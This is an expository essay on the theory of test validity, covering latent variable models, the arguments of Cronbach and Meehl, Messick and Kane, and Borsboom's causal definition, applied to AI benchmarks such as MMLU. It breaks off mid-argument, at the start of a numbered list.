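# The causal theory of test validity and whether AI capabilities must exist to be measured

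## Tests, attributes and scores

In everyday use, test validity is the extent to which a test measures what its makers intend it to measure. Psychologists and educational researchers have argued about the idea for about a century, because they can't measure intelligence or anxiety directly and have to work from people's answers to questions. AI researchers have more recently run into the same difficulty, since they have to infer what a system can do from its score.

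Suppose a nurse reads 38.5 °C off a mercury thermometer, and an AI company reports that its new large language model (a system that learns to produce text by predicting the next word) scored 80% on a set of questions whose makers call it a test of "reasoning ability". The nurse's patient has a temperature whether or not anyone takes it. Mercury expands as the temperature rises, and the manufacturer has marked the glass to show how many degrees each length of mercury represents. The reading depends on some physical theory. According to a passage quoted on DevelopSense, a website about software testing, it relies on mercury expanding linearly with temperature and on water boiling at 100°. But the theory is well established, and anyone who doubts a thermometer can check it in boiling water.

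The corresponding account of the benchmark score would be that language models differ in how much reasoning ability they have, and that a model with more of it answers more questions correctly. That may well be true, but the 80% score does not establish it, because a model could also score 80% if its training text included the questions and their answers. It is also unclear what would correspond to the boiling water. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a robot has no pulse, so a reading of zero would not mean that the robot was dead.

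### The basic terms

A test is a procedure that presents tasks or questions, called items, to test-takers and applies a scoring rule to their responses. The score is the number that the rule assigns, often the percentage of correct answers.

A benchmark is a test for AI systems. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes one as a curated set of questions and answers that allows an objective measure of how a model performs. Scoring is simple when the items offer a fixed choice of answers. When the model writes free text, the grader is often another language model, which may favour longer answers or the answer it reads first. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a benchmark score depends on the choice of tasks, the wording of the prompts and how the software extracts the final answer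 from the model's text. It also cautions that a shared leaderboard does not by itself show that the benchmarks on it share a construct.

An attribute is the property that a test is supposed to measure, such as temperature for a thermometer, vocabulary size for a vocabulary test, or perhaps reasoning ability for an AI benchmark. A construct is a theoretical concept that researchers use to describe or explain scores, and it may or may not refer to a real attribute. Phlogiston, the substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought burning released, was a construct that referred to nothing real. Psychologists have disagreed most about the construct of intelligence. Borsboom's (2003) dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, mentions a study in which several theorists were asked to define intelligence and each gave a slightly different answer.

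A capability is what an AI system can do beyond the particular items it was tested on. Kearns writes that users and policymakers care whether a system can do mathematics, since that determines whether it can file their taxes, rather than how it does on any one mathematics benchmark. Yet AI researchers tend to report benchmark results as if the score and the capability were the same thing. Kearns writes that a capability is what social scientists call a construct. Calling something a capability does not establish that a corresponding attribute exists.

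### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which a test gives the same person similar scores on repeated attempts when nothing relevant has changed. Scores can still vary by chance, as when a test-taker is tired one day and rested the next, or makes a lucky guess. A language model can give different answers to the same question on different runs, because the software usually picks each next word at random from a range of likely ones.

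Validity concerns how a test's scores relate to the attribute it is meant to measure. A bathroom scale is highly reliable, but it is not a valid test of vocabulary. Its readings would correlate with vocabulary among schoolchildren, since older children weigh more and know more words, but gaining weight does not increase a child's vocabulary. A benchmark can also be reliable without being valid. A model that has memorised the answer key will get the same high score tomorrow as today, but that score indicates little about its reasoning.

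A test needs some reliability before it can measure anything well, because scores that vary randomly from one run to the next cannot closely track a stable attribute.

Validation is research into whether a claim of validity holds. *Validity and Truth* (Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh, 2003) compares validity to truth and validation to verification. A claim can be true before anyone has checked it, and checking can go wrong.

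### When the attribute produces the scores

Researchers usually cannot observe an attribute such as reasoning ability, so they write it into a statistical model as a latent variable, meaning a variable that nobody observes and that they infer from several observed scores. The technique goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman, who in 1904 used it on intelligence tests. In the most common version, the reflective model, the latent variable produces the scores, and the scores reflect it. The simplest form is linear:

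score = intercept + loading × attribute + error

or, for item number *i*, in the usual symbols,

*xᵢ* = *νᵢ* + *λᵢξ* + *εᵢ*

Here *ξ* is the test-taker's level of the attribute. The intercept *νᵢ* is the expected score for someone whose level is zero. The loading *λᵢ* is how much the expected score rises when the attribute rises by one unit. The error *εᵢ* covers everything else that affects the score, such as tiredness or an oddly worded question.

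To make loadings comparable, researchers often standardize both score and attribute, rescaling them so that each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. (Variance is the usual measure of how widely values spread around their average; its square root is the standard deviation.) If the error is unrelated to the attribute, the variance of the scores then splits in two:

1 = *λ*² + variance of the error

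If a test has a loading of 0.8 on an attribute, the attribute accounts for 0.8² = 64% of the variance in scores, and the other 36% is error. Someone one standard deviation above average on the attribute will, on average, score 0.8 standard deviations above average on the test.

Researchers can calculate a test's loading on a latent variable that nobody has observed by using several tests. If the latent variable is the only thing the tests have in common, the correlation between any two of them equals the product of their loadings. In an example with three tests, A and B correlate at 0.64, and each correlates with C at 0.48. Multiplying A's two correlations and dividing by the correlation between B and C gives 0.64 × 0.48 / 0.48 = 0.64, which is the square of A's loading, so the loading is 0.8. The same calculation gives 0.8 for B and 0.6 for C.

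Language models provide a real case with almost the same numbers. Kearns describes a 2024 study in which Ilić and Gignac analysed the scores of 591 models on the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. They found that every benchmark loaded on a single latent variable, with an average loading of 0.81, and that this variable accounted for 65.6% of the variance. They named it "Artificial General Ability". That name is an interpretation, since the loadings would be the same whatever the variable was called. Kearns suspects that such latent variables are largely proxies for model size.

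A straight line fits badly when an item is scored right or wrong, because a probability cannot rise above 1. Item response theory, a family of models that educational testers developed for such items, replaces the line with a curve that relates the attribute to the probability of a correct answer. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, illustrate this with two imaginary siblings answering an easy sum. John, whose intelligence is two standard deviations below average, has a 0.70 probability of getting it right, and Jane, who is one standard deviation above average, has a 0.99 probability. According to the review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), researchers now use item response theory to infer the abilities of language models and the difficulty of benchmark items together.

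None of this shows that the latent variable corresponds to an attribute. Borsboom and colleagues cite a 1978 demonstration by Wood in which people tossed coins and the tosses counted as their answers to test items. The results fit the Rasch model, a standard model in item response theory, perfectly. Presumably nobody would conclude that the participants differed in their ability to toss heads.

### When the scores make up the index

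Some variables stand in the opposite relation to their indicators. The usual example is socioeconomic status, which Edwards and Bagozzi give as a composite of occupation, education and income. In a formative model such as this one, the latent variable is a weighted summary of the observed quantities:

index = constant + (weight₁ × income) + (weight₂ × education) + (weight₃ × occupation) + residual

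The residual stands for anything that belongs to the index but is missing from the list, and many practical indices leave it out. If a researcher gives income a weight of 0.5, a person whose income rises by one standard deviation moves up 0.5 on the index, provided their education and occupation stay the same. Borsboom and colleagues observe that a raise in salary changes a person's socioeconomic status, but the change in status does not cause the raise. With temperature, the causation runs the other way. Warming a room raises the reading on every thermometer in it, while holding a match under one thermometer barely changes the temperature of the room.

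The direction of the arrow therefore determines what a change in a score means and what could count as a mistake. In a reflective model the attribute is distinct from the score, so a test can overstate or understate a person's level. A formative index depends partly on a choice of weights. One researcher might choose the weights that best predict health and another might choose weights to predict voting, and neither would have got socioeconomic status wrong.

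With benchmarks, it is hard to tell which case applies. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test covering many subjects, contains 303 questions on chemistry and 1,763 on law, by the count of Sühr and colleagues. Suppose model A answers 90% of the law questions and 50% of the chemistry questions correctly, while model B answers 70% and 95%. Averaged over all these questions, A scores 84% and B scores 74%, but if the two subjects are weighted equally, B leads by 82.5% to 70%. If the average is a formative index, the ranking depends on how many questions of each kind the makers happened to collect. If some general attribute lies behind the answers in both subjects, there is a fact about which model has more of it, and the average is a rough estimate of it. Sühr and colleagues think it absurd to say that extra training on legal questions would raise a model's "general intelligence", though it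 would raise the average, much as the salary raises the index.

Statistics alone cannot show whether an attribute causes its indicators or the indicators cause a composite. *Formative and Reflective Models*, a note on a website devoted to the Rasch model, argues that the model describes only associations and that its fit to the data cannot distinguish the two cases. A researcher can find the direction only by knowing how the scores are produced, or by changing one variable and observing which others change.

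### Two attitudes and two answers

In philosophy, a realist about an attribute holds that it exists independently of anyone's attempts to measure it, and usually also that it helps to cause what people observe. An instrumentalist treats the attribute's name as a tool for summarising observations and predicting new ones, and does not require that it refer to anything. The same person can be a realist about temperature and an instrumentalist about socioeconomic status. An instrumentalist about reasoning ability could use an AI model's score to predict how it will do on new problems without supposing that the score measures a quantity in the model.

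In his dissertation, Borsboom describes problems with both attitudes. Scientific theories simplify, so nothing exists exactly as they describe it, and a realist has to explain how a theory that is literally false can still be about something real. An instrumentalist avoids that problem but gives up much of the explanation that theories were supposed to provide, since "reasoning ability" cannot explain right answers if it is only a summary of them.

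There are likewise two main answers to what makes a test valid. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) hold in *The Concept of Validity* that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. The educational measurement theorist Michael Kane developed the argument-based approach, in which validity is the degree to which evidence and argument support a particular interpretation or use of the scores.

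## From the test to the interpretation of its scores, 1927 to 2014

Kane's approach came late in a long development that began much closer to the everyday idea of validity. In 1927 the American psychologist Truman Kelley wrote that the problem of validity was whether a test "really measures what it purports to measure". Hathcoat (2013) explains in *Validity Semantics in Educational and Psychological Assessment* that, on this view, the test itself is either valid or invalid. A vocabulary test is valid if it measures vocabulary, no matter who uses the scores or why.

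Kelley's definition provides no way to check whether a test is valid. In practice, testers mostly judged a test by how well its scores correlated with a criterion, meaning an outcome they wanted to predict, such as school grades or output at work. By the 1940s some psychologists held that a test was valid for anything it predicted.

This works well when the criterion closely resembles the test, as when an employer gives a typing test to people who want to be typists. It works less well for intelligence. If a psychologist checks an intelligence test against school grades, someone can reasonably ask whether grades measure intelligence well. Answering that requires another criterion, and so on without end. Hathcoat illustrates the problem with an example from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. Someone who sorts apples by colour can't tell whether colour separates good apples from bad without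 already knowing something about which apples are good.

Testers could also justify a test by its content. A teacher who writes a geometry test can list what the course covered and sample questions from the list, but a tester has no such list for anxiety.

### Validity without a criterion

Between 1950 and 1954 a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what test developers should investigate before publishing a test. It distinguished four types of validation. Predictive validation compares scores with a later criterion, concurrent validation compares them with a criterion measured at about the same time, and content validation shows that the items are a fair sample of some body of tasks. The fourth type, construct validation, was the committee's main innovation. Two of its members, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, explained in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*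 (1955) that it was for cases in which researchers accept no criterion or body of content as an adequate definition of the quality they want to measure.

Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a psychologist who suspects that patients who count the dots in a drawing are compulsively rigid, and who uses a psychiatrist's ratings of rigidity as the criterion. One patient does not count the dots, but the psychiatrist has rated him as rigid, partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter. Counting dots may be as good a sign of rigidity as straightening blotters, so it would be arbitrary to judge the test by the psychiatrist's rating.

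People can even come to trust a test more than the criterion they first judged it by. They first judged temperature by touch, and they took the mercury thermometer seriously because its readings roughly agreed with what they felt. They then found that different observers agreed closely on the readings, and that samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading. Physicists eventually explained the expansion of mercury with the kinetic theory of heat, and nobody now corrects a thermometer by touch. Cronbach and Meehl think something similar happened with Alfred Binet's intelligence scale, which psychologists first valued because it agreed with teachers' judgments. By 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained that he was stupid, psychologists would look for an explanation in his study habits or personality instead of discarding the test.

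The parallel is incomplete, though, because psychologists had nothing comparable to the kinetic theory to explain how intelligence produces correct answers.

### A small nomological network

Cronbach and Meehl argue that when no criterion defines anxiety, the word gets its meaning from a nomological network, the set of lawlike relations that connect a construct to other constructs and to things people can observe. On this account, we say what anxiety is by stating the laws in which it occurs. At least some of those laws must involve observations, because otherwise no result could count against the theory.

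A small network for anxiety might contain three predictions about a new questionnaire. The first two come from an example by Hathcoat, and the correlations in the last column are invented.

| Compared with the new anxiety test | Predicted correlation | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on a depression test | Positive | 0.55 |
| Scores on a self-esteem test | Negative | −0.40 |
| Social class | None | 0.03 |

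These results would only modestly support the claim that the new test measures anxiety, because many other things could produce the same pattern. If the correlation with depression were instead zero, the new test might not measure anxiety, the depression test might not measure depression, or the theory that anxious people tend to be depressed might be wrong. The result alone would not show which. Cronbach and Meehl allow researchers to revise the theory in such a case, but require them to test the revision on fresh data.

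A negligible correlation can be as informative as a strong one. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a "test X" whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, or it might measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would also take the news badly. In further studies, the scores correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. If the test measured ambition, one would expect correlations with social class and vocational aims, but these are negligible.

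Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske gave these two kinds of evidence their usual names in 1959. Convergent evidence shows that different measures of the same construct agree, and discriminant evidence shows that measures of different constructs do not agree too closely. They also recommended measuring several constructs by several methods, because two tests can correlate just by sharing a format. Suppose researchers measure students' anxiety and ambition, each with a questionnaire and with ratings by roommates. A correlation of 0.55 between the anxiety questionnaire and the anxiety ratings is convergent evidence, and a correlation of 0.15 between the two questionnaires is discriminant evidence. If the two questionnaires correlated at 0.60, researchers would have to consider whether some students agree with whatever statement they read. Cronbach and Meehl mention a similar problem with a test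 of interpreting data, on which scores depended heavily on a tendency to answer "probably true" rather than "certainly true".

Such correlations can sometimes put rough limits on how much of a test's variance the construct explains. In another of their examples, a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, which by definition has nothing to do with creativity. At least 16% (0.40²) of the creativity test's reliable variance is therefore irrelevant. The test also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory problem that requires some creativity, which suggests that creativity accounts for at least 36% (0.60²) of the variance and at most 84%. The lower limit is tentative, since the test and the laboratory problem may also share something unrelated to creativity.

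### Whether the construct refers to anything

Cronbach and Meehl took the idea of the network from logical empiricism, a philosophical movement whose members included Rudolf Carnap and Carl Hempel. The logical empiricists wanted to connect theoretical terms such as "electron" to observations without making metaphysical claims about what lies behind them. If "anxiety" means whatever stands in certain relations to depression, self-esteem and sweating palms, psychologists can use the word, test predictions about it and improve their questionnaires without deciding whether anxiety is a real attribute.

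Hathcoat points out that changing one of the relations, so that anxiety goes with high self-esteem, changes the meaning of the word. A realist would want to say that psychologists had been wrong about anxiety, but that anxiety itself had stayed the same. Cronbach and Meehl describe several such revisions in an imaginary programme of research on intelligence. Vocabulary, arithmetic and general information correlate, so the researcher reinterprets intelligence as skill with words. Then a block puzzle, which the tester explains in mime, correlates strongly with the same tests, and the researcher has to reinterpret intelligence again. It's unclear whether the researcher has learned more about one attribute or has twice changed what "intelligence" means.

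The 1955 paper leaves room for real attributes without requiring them, although Hathcoat reads it as a strong departure from realism. Cronbach and Meehl define a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance", and they ask which constructs account for the variance in scores, which sounds like a question about causes. But they also write that researchers can only adopt a construct, never demonstrate that it is correct.

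Cronbach and Meehl admitted that psychology worked with "crude, half-explicit formulations", and according to Hathcoat there is now relative consensus that nobody has found the lawlike networks they described. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to use networks to quantify validity, and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown.

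Another remark by Cronbach and Meehl in the paper had more influence: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." They were discussing the Rorschach test, in which people describe what they see in inkblots and clinicians draw dozens of conclusions from the answers. Some of those conclusions might be sound and others not, so they thought it naive to ask whether the test was valid.

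### Messick's single judgment

Cronbach and Meehl proposed construct validity as one of four types, and said that they did not prefer it to the others. Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service in the United States, argued in *Validity* (1987) that construct validity is the only type, and that studies of content or prediction merely supply different lines of evidence for it. In a widely cited chapter of 1989, he defined validity as an integrated judgment of how far evidence and theory support the adequacy and appropriateness of the inferences and actions that people base on scores.

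The word "actions" considerably widened the subject. Messick's framework has two justifications for a test, evidence and consequences, and applies each to both the interpretation and the use of scores. For example, an employer who selects translators with a vocabulary test needs evidence that the scores reflect vocabulary and that people with larger vocabularies translate better. The employer should also consider what calling the test a measure of "verbal intelligence" implies about the people who did badly, and what happens to rejected applicants. Messick regarded all of these as parts of a single evaluation. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* he called the older division into content, criterion and construct validity fragmented and incomplete, especially because it left out values and social consequences.

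Messick (1988), in *Meaning and Values in Test Validation*, argues that because people act on scores, an account of validity must cover the ethics of testing as well as the science. An example from Shepard's 1993 chapter, *Evaluating Test Validity*, illustrates this. American schools used readiness tests to decide which children should spend an extra year in kindergarten, although the extra year had shown no academic benefit. Even a perfectly accurate test of readiness would not have justified holding those children back.

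Messick was open to realism. In a 1998 passage quoted by Hathcoat, he wrote that constructs are fallible attempts to describe traits that exist independently of the researcher. But he added that some useful constructs have no counterpart in reality, and his definition of validity does not exclude them.

### Kane's chain of inferences

Messick's account gave test developers no obvious place to begin or end validation, because it took validity to cover everything that bears on the meaning and use of a score. *Reflections on a framework for validation five years on*, from the examining organisation Cambridge Assessment, says that validation on this account would demand a monumental effort. In *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, the report that preceded his better-known article of 1992, Kane (1990) noted that developers had plenty of instructions for collecting each kind of evidence but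 very little guidance on which kind they needed. He compared them to airline passengers whose pilot has lost his compass but is pleased with the tail wind. Without that guidance, developers could simply collect whatever evidence was easiest to get.

Kane's solution was to write down the reasoning that leads from the score to the conclusion. He calls this reasoning the interpretive argument, and the case for believing it the validity argument. Once the assumptions are written down, researchers can concentrate on the doubtful ones, since more evidence for an assumption everyone already accepts adds little.

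By the time Kane published *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013), the usual chain had four inferences. Brennan (2013), in *Commentary on "Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores"*, lists them as scoring, generalization, extrapolation and decision rules. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments* uses the same scheme but calls the last step "implications". In 1990, Kane gave the example of a college that uses an algebra test to place new students in either calculus or remedial algebra. Suppose a student named Ana answers 28 of the 40 questions on such a test correctly, and the college requires 26 correct answers for calculus.

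**Scoring** is the inference from Ana's answers to her score of 28. The college assumes that the answer key is correct, that the scorer applied it the same way to everyone, and that Ana took the test under proper conditions. An error in the key or evidence that she copied her answers could defeat this inference. If three of her answers were marked correct only because the key was wrong, her real score would be 25, which would place her in the other course.

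**Generalization** leads from 28 out of 40 on this test to how Ana would do on similar questions on other occasions. Kane observes that people report that a student "got a 60" without adding the date, the room and the name of the scorer, because they assume that these don't matter. They also assume that the questions are a large enough and fair enough sample. If the 40 questions are a random sample from a large pool, the standard error, which measures how far the result is likely to vary by chance, is

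√(0.70 × 0.30 / 40) ≈ 0.072

or about 7 percentage points. On 40 questions that is roughly three correct answers, and Ana is only two above the cutoff. A student who could answer exactly 70% of the whole pool would still get fewer than 26 right on about 19% of such tests. Generalization would fail more seriously if all 40 questions concerned linear equations and the college described the result as skill in algebra.

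**Extrapolation** is the inference from algebra on a test to algebra in a calculus course. The college assumes that the test questions require the same skills as the course. Kane suggests checking which algebraic techniques students use in the calculus course, so that the college can claim that particular skills are prerequisites instead of just "algebra". The inference would fail if Ana had found many of her answers by trying each multiple-choice option, since a calculus problem doesn't come with options. It would also fail if the course depended mainly on topics that the test left out.

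**Decision** leads from Ana's readiness to her place in the calculus class. Even a perfect measure of her algebra would not settle where to place her. The college has to assume that 26 is a sensible cutoff, that the remedial course teaches the algebra weaker students lack, and that students who pass the test would gain little from that course. It also has to assume that preventing failures in calculus is worth the cost of a test and a second course, and that redesigning calculus to let students work at different speeds would not work better. If students who scored 28 failed calculus as often as students who scored 20, the cutoff would do no good. Errors at this step may be common. *Validity Argument for Assessment Development* (2018) cites research by Scott-Clayton, Crosta and Belfield suggesting that mathematics placement tests may put close to 25% of students in the wrong remedial course.

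The effect of a failure depends on where it occurs. If the calculus teacher teaches all the necessary algebra in class, the college has no reason to keep low scorers out, but Ana's 28 still indicates how well she does algebra. If the questions are so wordy that the test largely measures reading, the college can no longer use her score to draw conclusions about her algebra, or therefore about her readiness.

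Checking an assumption usually involves making others. For example, a study of whether high scorers pass calculus assumes that calculus grades mean something. Kane's answer to this regress is that scientists always take some things for granted. A psychologist who measures reaction times trusts the electronic timer unless there is a specific reason to doubt it. Validation therefore never proves an interpretation, but an interpretation deserves more confidence if it survives serious attempts to refute it.

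### When the score is said to reflect a theoretical construct

The college didn't have to say what goes on in Ana's head, or whether "skill in algebra" is a single attribute. Hathcoat concludes that the argument-based approach is neutral about realism, at least until someone proposes a particular interpretation. He quotes Kane's 2009 remark that one can find out whether a person can do a job without any deep understanding of how they do it.

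The requirements change if the college announces that 28 out of 40 reflects Ana's "mathematical reasoning ability". Kane calls this a theory-based inference, which assumes that the theory behind it is sound. The college would then need a theory of mathematical reasoning, some reason to think that these questions elicit it, and evidence for the theory itself, often from the same studies that test the interpretation of the scores. Kane gives the example of measuring how authoritarian managers are by asking how much they like the colour green. This would normally be absurd, but if a well-supported theory connected authoritarianism with a liking for green, the question would become a plausible measure, much as astronomers use the colour of a star to estimate its temperature.

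Claims about mental processes need particular care. Kane cites the science educator Leo Nedelsky's point that items measure comprehension rather than recall only if they present new problems. If Ana practised forty almost identical questions the week before, that would matter a good deal to the claim about reasoning, but perhaps rather little to the prediction that she will cope with the algebra in calculus. Nobody can tell from the questions alone whether she reasoned or remembered, because answering even a simple item involves many processes, starting with reading the instructions.

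So Kane does require more evidence and theory for stronger claims, but he does not make the existence of the attribute a separate condition of validity. Borsboom and colleagues later objected to this omission, and Kane replied.

### One test, several uses

The best reason for attaching validity to interpretations is that people use the same scores for different purposes, and the evidence often supports one purpose but not another. ACT, which runs one of the main American admissions tests, has put forward four purposes for its scores, including admission and course placement, according to *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 17* (2026). A study showing that the scores predict first-year grades would help justify using them for admission, but it would not show where to set the cutoff for calculus or whether students below it would benefit from a remedial course.

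Kane makes the same point about the algebra test. Suppose the college also uses it to place students in science courses, then finds that the scores don't predict how they do in science. The college should stop using the test for science, but the finding gives it no reason to stop using the test for mathematics. Anyone who has to call the test simply valid or invalid will either seem to approve the bad use or discard the good one. A test can also work in general but fail at a particular institution. Johnson and Riazi used Kane's model and a related one to examine a standardised test that an institution in the Pacific used to place students in its English programme, and found serious doubts about its validity there.

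Researchers can interpret the same score in several ways even when they have no decision to make. Kane writes that interpretations "are made, not found", and mentions a test in which students answer questions about short passages. The score could indicate skill at answering questions about passages, reading comprehension, verbal aptitude or intelligence. The evidence for the first, modest interpretation will usually be stronger than the evidence for the more ambitious ones, and the questions do not determine which one a tester must adopt.

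By the end of the century this had become the official position in the United States, set out in the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which the American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education publish jointly. The 1985 edition already tied validity to the appropriateness, meaningfulness and usefulness of specific inferences from scores. The 1999 edition defined it as the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretation of scores "entailed by proposed uses". The 2014 edition changed the wording slightly, to interpretations "for proposed uses of tests" (quoted in Shepard, 2016).

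Under this definition, validity is a matter of degree, and it can change as evidence accumulates even if the test stays the same. Attributes are not part of the definition, so a college can meet it by showing that its placement scores predict success in calculus and that its remedial course helps the students who take it, without taking a position on whether mathematical ability exists.

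## The causal definition of validity, 2003 and 2004

In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003), published a year before their definition of validity, Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden, then at the University of Amsterdam, argued that many psychologists already assumed that such abilities exist, often without noticing. They reasoned that researchers who fit a reflective model to test scores and then report an estimate of someone's intelligence are assuming that there is something to estimate.

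### Why estimating an attribute presupposes that it exists

Psychologists use the term "latent variable" for two things. One is a symbol in an equation, such as the *ξ* in the formula for a test score. The other is a number that they calculate from people's answers, usually a weighted sum. Textbooks describe the sum as an estimate of the latent variable, but psychologists give intelligence tests to learn something about the person, not to estimate a symbol. The authors ask what that something could be.

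One answer, operationalism, is that there is nothing beyond the sum, because a concept means no more than the procedure for measuring it. Suppose a test has three items, a, b and c. On this view, a and b together measure one thing, and b and c together measure another, because the procedures differ. It then makes no sense to ask whether all three items measure the same attribute, although psychometricians (specialists in the statistics of mental tests) ask this constantly. Adaptive testing would make no sense either, because it places people who answer different questions on one scale.

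The weights in the sum come from the loadings, which researchers calculate on the assumption that one variable lies behind all the answers. An instrumentalist might reply that the model is just a convenient way of reducing forty answers to one number, but without that assumption she has no particular reason to prefer those weights to any others. She could choose the weights that best predict some outcome, such as school grades, but then she would be building a formative index.

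The authors' main argument for realism is that testers can be wrong. If a test has a loading of 0.8 and normally distributed errors, and one person is half a standard deviation more intelligent than another, the less intelligent person will get the higher score about 32% of the time. A tester who goes by the scores will then rank them in the wrong order. A ranking can be wrong only if there is a right one, so both people must have some level of intelligence apart from their scores. The authors quote Samuel Messick, who wrote that "one must be an ontological realist in order to be an epistemological fallibilist," meaning that anyone who admits they could be mistaken about a thing has already assumed it exists.

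The same argument applies to Bayesian statistics, even though Bayesians treat probability as a degree of belief and so may seem to avoid any commitment to a true value. Before looking at the data, a Bayesian spreads a total probability of 1 over the possible values, which amounts to being certain that one of them is correct. The argument is also compatible with the view of many psychometricians that all models are false, since a model that assumes intelligence is normally distributed is false only if intelligence has some other distribution.

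Very different models can fit the same data equally well, which is a problem for anyone who gives up on truth and asks only that a model fit the data. The paper describes two models that predict exactly the same correlations between test scores, although one contains a single latent variable and the other contains two that correlate with each other. If "true" means only "fits the data", assuming one model is the same as assuming the other, so a researcher could estimate the correlation between two latent variables while assuming that there is only one. A model of personality with five continuous dimensions also implies the same means, variances and covariances (correlations before standardizing) as a model with six distinct types of people. Most people would think it matters whether human beings differ by degree or fall into six types.

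None of this shows that intelligence exists. Borsboom and colleagues say that a good fit doesn't oblige anyone to believe in the latent variable, and that a researcher can assume it exists provisionally, much as statisticians treat a sample as random when it isn't. They also allow that constructivists, who think that people construct latent variables, might find some other way to make sense of estimation. They suspect that few latent variables in psychology would satisfy philosophers such as Ian Hacking, realists who demand strong evidence for any particular entity. They conclude only that researchers who use a reflective model to estimate an attribute can't consistently call that attribute a fiction.

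### Differences between people and changes within a person

If the attribute is real and separate from the scores, something must connect the two, and the natural candidate is causation. Borsboom and colleagues think researchers can defend a causal claim about differences between people. A difference in intelligence meets John Stuart Mill's classic conditions for causing a difference in expected scores if it comes first, if people who differ in intelligence also differ in their expected scores, and if people who don't differ in intelligence have the same expected scores. Even this claim has a weakness, because researchers usually can't identify the attribute apart from the scores it is supposed to cause.

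The authors argue that models of test scores do not support the claim that Einstein could not have come up with *E* = *mc*² without his extraordinary intelligence. A cause has to vary along with its effect, but in the standard model Einstein's level of intelligence is a constant. If we try to spell out what it means to say that he would have scored lower had he been less intelligent, we end up comparing him with someone else. For example, Einstein would certainly have failed the test if he had had the intelligence of a fruit fly, but we know this because we know how people differ from fruit flies, and it tells us nothing about how his mind worked.

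An invented example shows how a claim can be true of the differences between people but false of changes within one person. Anna types 40 words a minute and makes 6 errors per 100 words. Ben types 60 words a minute with 4 errors, and Chloe types 80 with 2. Faster typists make fewer errors, so a researcher might explain the differences by a latent variable called typing skill. However, each typist makes one more error per 100 words for every 10 words a minute they speed up. If Anna hurries and types 60 words a minute, she will make 8 errors, twice as many as Ben at the same speed. The researcher has described the differences between the typists correctly, but anyone who used that description to predict what happens when Anna types faster would wrongly expect her to make fewer errors.

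Height doesn't have this problem. If Einstein puts on platform shoes, he can reach the same shelf as a taller man, so the difference the shoes make is the same kind as the difference between two people. Nobody has shown that intelligence behaves this way. The paper cites simulations by Peter Molenaar and colleagues in which one person's answers depended on a single latent variable, another's on two, and so on. When the researchers compared these simulated people at a single point in time, a model with only one or two latent variables fitted the data very well, even when it was wrong for most of the individuals. Studies of real people have found similar discrepancies for the five-factor model of personality.

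The authors therefore distinguish three possibilities. A construct is locally homogeneous if it varies within a person in the same way as it varies between people, as height does. If anxiety is like this, a person is more anxious on Monday than on Friday in the same sense that she is more anxious than her neighbour. A construct is locally heterogeneous if its parts vary together over time in different ways for different people, so that distress is one thing for some people and several things for others. A construct is locally irrelevant if it distinguishes people from one another but hardly varies within anyone, as might be true of a very stable trait. The authors don't think that a locally irrelevant construct should be used to explain what an individual does. They found it "disturbing and slightly embarrassing" that psychologists could not say which description fits intelligence.

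The caution also applies to machines. When researchers find a general factor in the scores of 591 language models, they learn how the models differ, but the factor doesn't show what happens inside any one model when it answers a question.

### From a true sentence to a cause

Before arriving at their definition of validity, Borsboom and colleagues proposed in *Validity and Truth*, also from 2003, that an IQ test is valid for measuring intelligence if and only if the sentence "IQ-scores measure intelligence" is true. Whether it is true depends on what "measure" means, and they found that this differs among the main theories of measurement.

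According to fundamental measurement theory, measuring means assigning numbers that preserve relations we can observe, such as two rods laid end to end matching the length of a third. IQ scores don't do this, because two people with quite different patterns of answers can get the same IQ. On this theory the sentence is false, and most or all psychological tests are invalid.

Classical test theory, an older statistical theory of test scores, gives nearly the opposite result. It defines a person's true score as the average they would get if they took the same test repeatedly, with their memory wiped each time. If intelligence is the true score on the IQ test, then the test measures intelligence by definition, and every other test is equally valid for its own true score. In a model with a single latent variable, by contrast, the IQ test measures intelligence if expected scores rise with intelligence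 and depend systematically on nothing else.

The authors saw no compelling reason to choose one theory over the others, so they concluded that the meaning of validity was partly a matter of choice. They admitted surprise at agreeing with Messick that validity involves norms and values.

In the preface to his dissertation of the same year, Borsboom wrote that he no longer accepted this conclusion. He had come to think that the theories agree more than they seem to. Laying rods end to end is an experiment on a causal system, and the usual latent variable model is almost the same as a model in which one cause has several effects. Fundamental measurement theorists ask for experimental control, which is the strongest possible evidence that a test works. As an example of such control, Borsboom imagines changing a Mr. Brown's attitude towards the United Nations by exactly enough to raise his true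 score on one question from 0.90 to 0.92. But a theory of intelligence may imply that nobody can change a person's intelligence, and it would be odd to conclude that differences in intelligence therefore can't be measured. If we drop the demand for control, the attribute still has to exist, and differences in it still have to cause differences in the scores.

### The definition of 2004

These became the two conditions of the definition that Borsboom and colleagues published in *The Concept of Validity*. The article calls a test valid if both hold, and the dissertation has "if and only if" in place of "if". The argument for the stronger version runs roughly as follows:

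1. If an attribute does not exist, no test measures it.
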